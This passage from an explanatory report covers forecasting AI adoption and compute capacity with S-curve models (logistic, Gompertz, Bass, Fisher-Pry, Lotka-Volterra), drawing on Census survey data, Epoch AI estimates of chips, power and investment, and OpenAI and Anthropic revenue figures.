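The survey may give some earlier warning, because firms also report whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. In the working paper the expected share was 22%, and actual use was at about that level by July. Researchers at EIG, an American policy organisation, found that expected use began to climb in August 2024 and actual use began to rise faster about six months later. If expected use rises well above 25%, the lowest ceiling will be in doubt before actual use reaches that level.

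Differences between firms already make the lowest ceiling look doubtful. According to the working paper, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. A national ceiling of 25% is possible only if most other firms never adopt it. That could happen, since fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees use AI, and each of them counts as much as a large corporation in the national share. Weighted by employment, the overall share was 32%, compared with 18% when all firms count equally.

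These differences also cast doubt on fitting a single curve. From December to May, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, so the national figure combines a growing group with a nearly flat one. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated epidemic in two groups, one with 10% of the population and the other with 90%. Two versions with very different immunity in the large group produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Likewise, the national data so far contain little sign of whether small firms will take up AI late or never. To choose a ceiling, a forecaster would need evidence about what these firms could use AI for and what it would cost them.

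#### Why the older data cannot be joined on

The Bureau has asked firms about AI for longer than this, but the earlier answers don't belong in the same series because the question changed. Until November 2025 it asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any business function", which includes tasks such as drafting emails. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) shows the old series ending at about 10% and the new one averaging about 18% over its first four observations. Poleg's *Firms using AI* leaves a gap between the two series on its chart because the jump comes from the new definition, not from adoption.

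If a forecaster joined the series anyway, the change of wording would look like a burst of growth followed by a sharp slowdown, and the fitted ceiling would tend to land just above the latest value. Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 would close the gap, but it would be correct only if broad use had always been 1.8 times narrow use. Firms may well have taken up simple office tasks and production uses at different speeds. It is safer to fit the old series separately and check whether its growth rate is similar.

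Some observers had already seen a plateau in the old data. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the employment-weighted share in the Census survey had fallen by a point to 11%, with a sharp drop among the largest firms. It also cited a tracker in which daily use of generative AI at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% of working-age adults in a year. A logistic curve fitted then would probably have had a ceiling close to the latest value. Over the next eight months, the share under the broader question rose by four points. Because the wording changed, the plateau can't be strictly tested, but a dip over a few rounds was weak evidence for a permanent limit.

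### Gompertz and Bass curves

So far we have assumed that the curve is logistic and that only its parameters are uncertain. Other S-curves can fit the same early data but bend at a different height. Forecasters often use two of them, the Gompertz and Bass curves.

| Curve | Equation | Share of the ceiling at which growth is fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) | 50% |
| Gompertz | dN/dt = bN ln(K/N) | 1/e, about 37% |
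| Bass | dN/dt = (p + qN/K)(K − N) | 1/2 − p/(2q), always below 50% |

The Gompertz curve has the solution N(t) = K exp(−c exp(−bt)), where c sets the starting level and b is the speed at which growth fades. Growth per member falls by the same percentage in every unit of time, as *Tumour sizes and plateau of COVID-19 infections* (2020) assumes for the spread of the virus. Growth peaks early, and the curve then approaches its ceiling slowly. A forecaster who mistakes it for a logistic curve will estimate the ceiling as twice the level at which growth peaked, which is only about 74% of the true ceiling.

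The marketing scholar Frank Bass published his model in 1969 to forecast the sales of consumer durables. It separates two reasons for adopting a product. Some people adopt it independently of other users, for instance because of advertising, at a rate p. Others imitate existing users, at a rate that increases with their share and has the strength q. Starting from no users at time zero, the solution is:

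N(t) = K (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t))

If p is zero, the equation becomes logistic with r = q, and nobody will ever adopt the product unless somebody already has it. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 per year, growth is fastest when adoption reaches about 46% of the ceiling. If p is larger than q, growth is fastest on the first day, so the curve has no S shape. The logistic curve assumes that existing users bring in all the new ones, so the Bass curve is a better fit for AI products that people adopt partly because of advertising or because an employer provides them.

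For the Census figures, switching from a logistic to a Gompertz curve makes little difference at first. When both curves pass through 18% and 22% and have a ceiling of 100%, the logistic gives 37% for July 2028 and the Gompertz gives 35%. The long-range forecasts are much further apart, with the logistic reaching 90% of firms in late 2035 and the Gompertz in late 2040.

A good fit is not enough to choose between these curves. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study in which Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known growth processes and found that how well a model fit the data was not an adequate guide to whether it had produced them. Kucharavy and De Guio prefer the plain logistic because its parameters are easy to interpret and estimate, and they consider the asymmetric curves too complex to be very useful for forecasting. Simplicity is a fair reason to start with the logistic,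 but it doesn't make the date in 2035 more certain. A forecaster who publishes that date should also give the Gompertz date and the dates for other ceilings the data allow.

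## Setting the ceiling from chips, power and demand

When early data don't determine the ceiling, a forecaster can estimate it from whatever limits growth. For AI agents, this means estimating how much compute will be available on a given date and how many agents it can run.

More compute requires chips, electricity, money and paying customers, and the scarcest of these sets the limit. A calculator from a Stanford course applies this rule, known as Liebig's law of the minimum, by assuming that supply grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. By default, that input is energy, at 15% a year, although the world's computing capacity has been more than doubling every year. This method works only for inputs already in full use, because a slow-growing input with plenty of spare capacity does not yet limit growth.

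### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store data nearby. Advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists logic, packaging and HBM as the main bottlenecks in production, all in tight supply since 2023.

AI chip designers have much more room to increase their share of advanced logic than of packaging or memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and of its leading type of packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could in principle get eight times as much logic by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Other buyers used almost no HBM or advanced packaging, so the supply of these for AI can grow only as fast as factories increase production.

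Packaging was the major bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Somala (2026) reports in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Spending on HBM grew from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. This is consistent with a memory shortage but does not prove one, since newer chips also carry more memory.

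Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Power and grid connections

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a January 2026 estimate that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts (GW), about twice what New York City consumes. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at tens of GW. The estimates may differ partly because they include different things. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to estimate the power needed by whole data centres.

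In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the largest power capacity had 13 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest AI data centre in November 2026 as the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW for its computers. The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Developers can build a data centre faster than utilities can extend the grid to it. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) found that American transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete and that the average queue for connecting a new power plant had reached five years. Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own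 electricity. Amazon and Meta are building large gas plants next to their data centres, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*.

### Money and customers

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the construction. Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding.

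In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But Anthropic is one of the most successful companies in the industry, and investors may be less patient with others.

Demand would set the ceiling if customers refused to pay what compute costs, but in 2026 they wanted more compute than they could get. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity that year, and that its customers were still asking for more.

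### Which limit binds now?

On this evidence, memory and packaging were the tightest limits at the end of 2025. If electricity had been much scarcer, chip designers would have had less reason to buy up nearly the entire supply of both.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one organisation, though, and the component data stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's growth figures also measure chips sold rather than chips running, so a power shortage that left chips in storage would take time to appear in them. Analysts were already worried about such a shortage in mid-2026, when the technology analyst Evans described "frantic analysis of 'time to power'" in *Ways to think about token pricing*.

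### From compute to running agents

Only part of the world's compute is available for running agents, so the ceiling on their number is:

K = (total compute × share available for agents) / compute per agent

Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, so computing capacity can be measured in tokens per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could have written per second at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a capable model that anyone can download. The estimate depends heavily on how much the model must read before it writes. Coding agents read about 25,000 tokens per request on average, but long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

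Epoch AI assumed that each user needs at least 35 tokens per second, so dividing by 35 gives the number of agents. The last column of the table extends the result to all AI chips, since the GB200 and GB300 made up only about 40% of the total. It then divides by three, because Epoch AI estimates that running models for users uses about a third of AI's power, and training and experiments use the rest.

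| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Agents on these chips | Agents on a third of all AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 480 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 140 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 12 million |

The ceiling at the end of 2025 was therefore somewhere between 12 million and 480 million agents working round the clock. Other assumptions could widen this range. Thirty-five tokens per second suits a person waiting for an answer, but an agent working overnight could run more slowly, which would raise the ceiling. Epoch AI also thinks some leading models are much larger than Kimi K2.6, which would lower it.

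Another estimate of compute per agent comes from the human brain. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, puts the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly half the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. That is enough computing power to match 30 million brains, or 10 million using a third of the chips. This is close to the lowest figure in the table partly by luck, since an agent may need far more or far less computation than a brain.

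Forecasters can also start with a number of agents and work out the resources they would need. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* recommends this for energy. On the assumptions in the bottom row of the table, the entire stock of AI chips could run about 36 million agents on a little over 10 GW. A billion such agents would need at least 280 GW, more than half of average US electricity output in 2023. Anyone forecasting a billion agents by a given date therefore also has to predict a huge expansion of the power supply or a large drop in compute per agent.

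### Efficiency and prices

Halving the compute each agent uses doubles the ceiling, even with no new chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that global capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from running more agent work on each unit of computing power.

Estimates based on prices vary much more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, a rate that could be as low as threefold a year. Hardware alone improves more slowly. Sevilla and colleagues put the doubling time of computing power per dollar at two years, or 1.4-fold growth a year.

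These figures disagree mainly because they measure different things. The price of a fixed level of performance falls whenever a small new model matches a large old one, even if the chips stay the same. It also falls when sellers cut their profit margins, which does not free any compute. A forecaster counting agents as capable as last year's can justify a very fast rise in the ceiling. If they count the best agents available each year, the factor of 1.8 is safer to use, because developers use part of their efficiency gains for larger models.

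### How cheaper AI enlarges the market

Lower prices also change how much AI customers want. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, the quantity sold at price p is:

Q = A p^(−ε)

Total spending is then A p^(1−ε), where A is the size of the market at a price of 1. With ε = 1.5, halving the price multiplies sales by 2.8 and raises spending by 41%, so cheaper tokens bring in more money for chips. With ε = 0.5, the same price cut raises sales by 41% but lowers spending by 29%. A ceiling on demand therefore has to be stated for a particular price.

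Software development shows how large the market could be. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to use up to $300 worth of tokens per day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If 47% of all software engineers spent $300 on each of 250 working days, they would spend about $1 trillion a year. This is an extreme case, because engineers may not use their full allowance and few employers are as rich as Apple.

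Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens, at a fixed price and model size, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing 3.4-fold. If so, the price has to rise by a factor of (10/3.4)^(1/ε) a year to keep the two equal, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. This factor is 2.9 if ε is 1 and 1.7 if ε is 2. Epoch AI expects a "compute crunch" in which large models become more expensive and everyday users move to smaller ones.

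The tenfold figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes largely from counts of tokens that Google and other providers processed. The supply of tokens must therefore have grown about tenfold too, presumably with the help of smaller and more efficient models. Falling prices also account for some of the growth in use.

There is some evidence of strong demand within AI companies. Coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But their employer supplies the compute, so this doesn't measure what a paying customer would spend. Evans considers the crunch temporary because it came from sudden demand for a single use, software development, and a trillion dollars or more of data-centre investment is coming.

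### When the ceiling itself grows

The logistic equation has a fixed K, but all these estimates describe a ceiling that rises every year. Suppose that it grows exponentially at a rate g, so that K(t) = K₀ exp(gt), while the population still follows dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K). Let u = N/K be the share of the ceiling that the population has reached. Differentiating u gives:

du/dt = (dN/dt)/K − gN/K = ru(1 − u) − gu

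If r is greater than g, this rearranges to:

du/dt = (r − g) u (1 − u/(1 − g/r))

This is a logistic equation for u, with a growth rate of r − g and a ceiling of 1 − g/r. The share N/K therefore follows an S-curve and settles at 1 − g/r. From then on, N is a constant fraction of an exponentially growing ceiling, so it grows exponentially at the rate g instead of levelling off. If r is less than g, the ceiling grows faster than N can, and N/K shrinks towards zero.

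The table compares a fixed ceiling with one that doubles every year (g = 0.69). Both populations start with 10 members and a ceiling of 1,000, and both have r = 1.6 per year.

| Year | Members, fixed ceiling | Members, doubling ceiling | Share of doubling ceiling | Growth over the previous year, doubling ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1% | – |
| 2 | 199 | 225 | 6% | 4.7-fold |
| 4 | 859 | 3,660 | 23% | 3.8-fold |
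| 6 | 993 | 29,200 | 46% | 2.6-fold |
| 8 | 1,000 | 140,000 | 55% | 2.1-fold |
| 10 | 1,000 | 577,000 | 56% | 2.0-fold |

The share approaches 1 − 0.69/1.6, or 57%. Growth slows from nearly fivefold to twofold a year. A forecaster who fitted an ordinary logistic curve around year 6 would probably take the slowdown as a sign that a plateau was near.

Measured growth rates for AI hardware are mostly faster than a yearly doubling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI chip clusters had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, while their power needs had doubled yearly. More recently, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The next table shows where N/K would settle at each rate, again with r = 1.6.

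| What sets the ceiling | Growth per year | g | N/K settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 2-fold | 0.69 | 57% |
| Power of the largest site since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 0.83 | 48% |
| Performance of leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 43% |
| Computing capacity of the largest site since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 1.19 | 26% |
| World capacity to run agents, year to autumn 2026 | 4.6-fold | 1.53 | 5% |

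The last row is the most relevant to the number of agents. There the ceiling rises almost as fast as the population can multiply, so growth would hardly slow. But a share of 5% does not fit Epoch AI's report that Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. If agents already use most of the compute set aside for them, r must be much larger than g, and the number of agents follows the ceiling.

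A single company can grow faster than the ceiling on total compute for a while by taking compute from other users. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the total that year, so they could grow three- to fivefold by taking the rest before their growth depended entirely on new chips.

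A rising ceiling also hides how near the plateau is. If the ceiling in the first of these two tables stopped rising after year 8, the population would go from 55% to 90% of the ceiling in about 15 months. The earlier growth of N would not have shown when the ceiling would stop rising, so a forecaster has to look for that date in the plans for chip factories and power stations.

### Epoch AI's 2024 projection

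Sevilla and colleagues made a detailed forecast of this kind in August 2024. They asked how large a single training run, the computation that produces a model, could be by 2030. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, which would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as for OpenAI's GPT-4. They estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

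| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

For power, they started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained using 16,000 H100 chips and 27 MW of power capacity. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but they expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24 (4 × 2 × 3), so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 GW.

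Epoch AI then estimated that American data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-equipped developer could put about a quarter of that, or 8 GW, into one run. This was only slightly more than the run would need, so Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips. Overall, it concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible.

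By late 2026 the physical build-up was on schedule or ahead of it. According to the study, data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030. New Carlisle has already passed 1 GW, and if the record campus size keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 5 GW around October 2028. At the study's central growth rate, all American data centres together would add about 6 GW in the first year. Amazon's cloud division added 3.8 GW in twelve months and Microsoft 2 GW, according to Latitude Media, although some of this may be outside the United States.

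The projected chip supply is also close to the projection. The median estimate was that one developer would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year from 15 million at the start of 2026, it will reach about 590 million at the start of 2030. A developer that held a fifth of that stock and used 80% of its share for training would have about 94 million for training.

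The forecast was less accurate about memory and about which limits would be reached first. It cited predictions that HBM would grow by 45% to 60% a year, but the four largest chip designers' spending on it grew 2.7-fold in 2025. Higher prices may explain part of that increase. Memory and packaging also ran short before power did, but the forecast was for 2030, and power may be the tighter limit by then.

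The training runs are harder to check. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fourfold growth each year from its release in July 2025 would lead to 2 × 10²⁹ in late 2029. Epoch AI has recorded no larger run since Grok 4, but developers may be keeping larger runs secret or using their compute for other purposes. The study estimated only what would be feasible, so smaller runs would not refute it.

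### Will supply bend the curve soon?

One argument for an early bend is that growth in new computing capacity has already slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, and AI chip production can no longer grow by taking packaging and memory from other products. Power could be the next constraint. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that if the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. The largest power plant in the United States, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW.

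The opposing case is that investment has removed each bottleneck so far. Packaging was the main constraint in early 2025, yet the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year. Power is also cheap compared with the chips that use it. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to a developer's hardware costs, or 40% by 2030, so developers can afford to pay extra for electricity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that exponential growth in compute, investment and energy will likely continue until 2030. It names a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. It also allows for faster growth if AI takes over much of the research that raises the ceiling.

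The case for continued growth looks stronger for the next two years or so, because companies have already committed the money and begun building the sites. Into the 2030s, money becomes the harder limit. Investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% of American GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Four more doublings would take it to 22%, about equal to all investment in the American economy today. Spending growth will have to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. After that, the ceiling can rise only as fast as chips and models become more efficient.

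## Forecasting how one AI system replaces another

Companies keep releasing new AI models, so a forecaster may want to know how fast a new system will take customers from an old one. A forecast of total computing capacity doesn't show whose systems will use that capacity, so it helps to forecast each system's share instead. Because a share can't exceed 100%, this seems to avoid the hardest step in fitting an S-curve, which is estimating the ceiling.

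### The Fisher-Pry model

Fisher and Pry assumed that a new technology that has taken a few percent of the market from an older one will go on to take all of it. They also assumed that the percentage growth rate of the new technology's share is proportional to the share that the old one still holds. If f is the new technology's share, this gives:

df/dt = rf(1 − f)

This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1, so the logit, ln(f/(1 − f)), rises in a straight line. Since 1 − f is the old technology's share, f/(1 − f) is the ratio of new to old, which in this model grows by the same percentage every month.

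Suppose a new AI system has 5% of users in January and 10% in July, and the old system has the rest. The ratio of new users to old has grown from 0.053 to 0.111, a factor of 2.1 in six months. If the ratio keeps growing at that pace, the new system will have 33% of users a year after July and half of them about six months after that.

Marchetti derives the same line from work by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane on competing varieties of a species. If one variety has a reproductive advantage k, the ratio of its numbers to its rival's grows by a factor of 1/(1 − k) in each generation. After n generations it is:

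N₁/N₂ = R₀/(1 − k)ⁿ ≈ R₀ exp(kn)

R₀ is the starting ratio, and the approximation holds when k is small. The formula doesn't include the size of the niche, so the forecaster needs only the starting ratio and the advantage, and can measure both early. However, the advantage has to stay constant. Marchetti admits that this is hard to prove when competition lasts for decades and the rivals' technology keeps changing, but he says hundreds of cases behave as if it were true.

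A straight line also doesn't show that one product is taking the other's customers. If two products grow exponentially at different rates without affecting each other, the logit of either one's share is still a straight line, with a slope equal to the difference between the growth rates.

Fisher and Pry warned forecasters not to apply their model to substitutions "prior to their achieving a magnitude of a few percent". Wang, Foucart and Wan (2016) quote this warning in *Comeback kids* and explain that the smooth equation approximates the average of many individual decisions, so it works only when there are enough adopters for chance differences to cancel out. Marchetti found that growth rates usually stabilise once a technology has more than 5% of the market and are fairly erratic below 1%. Measurement errors also distort the logit most at such small shares.

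### When a third system arrives

In AI, a third system often appears before the second has finished replacing the first. When this happens, the systems' shares can't all follow logistic curves, because they have to add up to 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic dealt with this by treating systems differently depending on whether their shares were growing, levelling off or declining.

The shares of new systems rise along straight lines on the logit scale, and the shares of old systems fall along straight lines. One system's growth is ending, and it gets whatever share the others leave. Its share rises, peaks and begins to fall. Once the fall is close to a straight line on the logit scale, the forecaster extends that line and treats the system as declining. The oldest system still growing then gets the remainder.

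The table gives an invented example. System A declines and system C grows, both at a rate of 1 per year, and system B gets the rest.

| Year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 4 | 12% | 76% | 12% |
| 6 | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

A forecaster who drew a Fisher-Pry line through B's shares in years 0 and 2 would predict a 98% share for year 6, twice the correct figure, because the line does not account for C. To avoid this error, the forecaster would have had to allow for C in year 2, when its 2% share was still too small to apply the model to it.

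Marchetti called the absence of new entrants "an obvious weakness" of his energy forecasts. He thought it took a long time to matter because energy sources replace each other slowly. Steamships also replaced sailing ships slowly, taking almost 70 years to win half the American market. An AI company can release a strong rival system within months, so a forecast that leaves out new entrants goes wrong much sooner.

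The procedure also lacks a firm theoretical basis. Marchetti says that it worked in about a hundred cases, but that nobody had fully proved it equivalent to the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of competing species.

### The Lotka-Volterra equations

The Lotka-Volterra equations follow the number of members in each population instead of their shares. For two competitors, X and Y, Modis writes them in this form, with the symbols slightly simplified here:

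dX/dt = a₁X − b₁X² + c₁XY

dY/dt = a₂Y − b₂Y² + c₂XY

The first two terms of each equation describe logistic growth, with a₁ as the growth rate and b₁ as the crowding effect, so X alone would level off at a₁/b₁. The coefficient c₁ measures the effect of Y on X, and c₂ the effect of X on Y. A negative value means harm and a positive one means help. Modis lists six combinations:

| Relationship | Effects | Modis's market example |
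|---|---|---|
| Pure competition | Each harms the other | Two Greek mobile-phone companies |
| Predator and prey | One gains and the other loses | Television gains from new cinema films, but takes the cinema's audience |
| Mutualism | Each helps the other | Computer hardware and software |
| Commensalism | One gains and the other is unaffected | Car accessories gain from car sales |
| Amensalism | One loses and the other is unaffected | Fountain pens lost sales to ballpoint pens |
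| Neutralism | Neither affects the other | Swimwear and ski wear |

Unlike the Fisher-Pry model, these equations allow a new system to fail or to share the market permanently. When Y enters a market that X has already filled, Y's initial growth rate is a₂ + c₂(a₁/b₁), and Y can establish itself only if this is positive. Suppose that either system would reach 100 million customers on its own, with a = 1 per year and b = 0.01 per million customers. If c is −0.005 for both, each rival customer slows a system's growth half as much as one of its own customers does. The new system then starts growing at 50% a year, and both end up with about 67 million customers. If c is −0.012 for both, the new system's initial growth rate is −20% a year and it disappears, even though it has the same parameters as the established one.

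Modis reports that the model successfully forecast the competition between two Greek phone companies, Telestet and Panafon, which launched at the same time. Telestet took an early lead, but according to the fitted equations, each Panafon sale reduced Telestet's sales by 0.8, while each Telestet sale reduced Panafon's by only 0.6. Using data up to the end of 1995, the model predicted that Panafon would take the lead within a few months, and it had done so by mid-1996.

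The relationship between two products can also change. According to Modis's fit, fountain pen makers lost one sale for every two ballpoint pens sold from 1951 to 1973. They cut their prices for years without success, then turned the fountain pen into a luxury product. Modis could describe sales after 1973 using a separate S-curve for each product, with neither affecting the other's sales. Similarly, an AI company that sells access to its model benefits from every coding tool built on it, but it may later launch its own tool and compete with those customers. Coefficients fitted to the earlier period would then give the wrong forecast.

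Often there isn't enough data to estimate the coefficients at all. A model of two competitors has six, and a model of five has thirty. In *On inverse product cannibalisation*, Guidolin and Guseo (2018) fitted a related model to quarterly sales of Apple's iPhone and iPad. One of its parameters is the fraction of the iPad's remaining market that the iPhone can reach, so it should lie between 0 and 1. The best estimate was 42, with a 95% confidence interval from −1,233 to 1,318, even though the two products had been on sale together for about 30 quarters. Guidolin and Guseo therefore proposed a simpler model in which the iPhone could reach the iPad's whole remaining market and the iPad could reach none of the iPhone's.

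### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's ChatGPT competes with Anthropic's Claude. Both companies tend to report annualized revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio | Anthropic's share of the two | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 14% | 7 |
| End of 2025 | 9 | 20 | 0.45 | 31% | 29 |
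| Around August 2026 | 65 | 40 | 1.63 | 62% | 105 |

OpenAI's finance chief gave the 2025 figure of over $20 billion. The figures for August 2026 are less certain. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had passed $40 billion.

In the Fisher-Pry model, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's should grow at a constant rate. It grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and then 3.6-fold in about the next seven months. Extending the 2025 trend would have given a ratio of 0.8 in August 2026, half the reported ratio.

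A line through the last two points has the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's growing by 20% a month, to about 2.3 by the end of September. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported then that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. If that figure is right, the line implies about $164 billion for Anthropic, but according to other reports, Anthropic would pass $100 billion only by the end of the year. Steady growth from $65 billion to $100 billion over the five months to the end of the year would have put Anthropic at about $77 billion at the end of September, less than half of the Fisher-Pry forecast. The ratio would then have fallen to 1.1, and OpenAI would have been regaining share.

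The error may be in the August figures rather than the model. OpenAI's reported revenue rose from $40 billion to $70 billion in less than seven weeks. That would be extraordinary growth, so the $40 billion figure may have been out of date or measured something else. If OpenAI's revenue was really $55 billion in August, the same calculation gives $109 billion for Anthropic instead of $164 billion. Because an error of $15 billion in one input changes the result two months later by $55 billion, the method needs better data than press reports.

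The bigger problem is that neither company has replaced the other. OpenAI's revenue grew more than sixfold while it was losing share, and the two companies' combined revenue grew fifteenfold in 19 months. Market growth doesn't by itself bend a Fisher-Pry line, since the size of the market doesn't affect the ratio. But the main reason to expect a straight line is that one company's gain is the other's loss in a market of fixed size, and here each company could grow by finding new customers or obtaining more chips. Compute was so scarce in 2026 that the ratio may partly reflect which company had more of it.

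The two companies' shares also leave out Google, xAI and everyone else who sells AI models, so they are useful for comparing the two businesses but are not market shares.

### Do customers switch or use both?

Usage data can show more directly whether a new model takes customers from an old one. The economist Andrey Fradkin examined this in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. New models gained users quickly, and their use stabilised within weeks. Some releases mostly took business from competing models, while others mostly attracted new users. Many apps used several models at once.

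These findings conflict with the Fisher-Pry assumption that a successful newcomer goes on to take the whole market. They also affect what a forecaster should count. An app that uses three models counts as a customer of all three, so the models' shares of customers can add up to far more than 100%. Shares of spending, or of the text the models process, add up to 100%.

OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied more than 100 trillion tokens of use for *State of AI* (2025) and found that some groups of early users kept using a model much longer than people who joined later. A new model may therefore replace an old one quickly among occasional users and then more slowly once only committed users are left, which would bend the line on a logit plot.

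OpenRouter isn't typical of the market, because its customers can change models by editing a line of code. A company with a yearly contract and trained staff will probably switch more slowly. Customers elsewhere may also be less likely to use several models at once, since OpenRouter attracts developers who want a choice.

### Why several systems can survive

People may use a weaker AI system because its answers differ from those that everyone else gets. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models this with several people who use AI tools to produce something, such as a logo or a slogan. Each possible output has a value, and people who produce the same output each earn less from it. Users can make a tool's answers more or less varied, but they can't change how it ranks them.

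In a simplified version, suppose that tool A always gives an answer worth $3, tool B always gives a different answer worth $2, and people with the same answer split its value equally. A single user would choose A. With five users, three will choose A and two will choose B, so everyone earns $1 and the worse tool keeps 40% of the market. Nobody gains by switching, because a user who moved from B to A would earn $0.75 and one who moved from A to B would earn $0.67.

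Raghavan proves that a tool that ranks every output correctly can hold the whole market against any rival. If a tool's ranking has any error, some rival can take part of its market once there are enough users. The best tool for a single user can still have the smaller share when many people compete.

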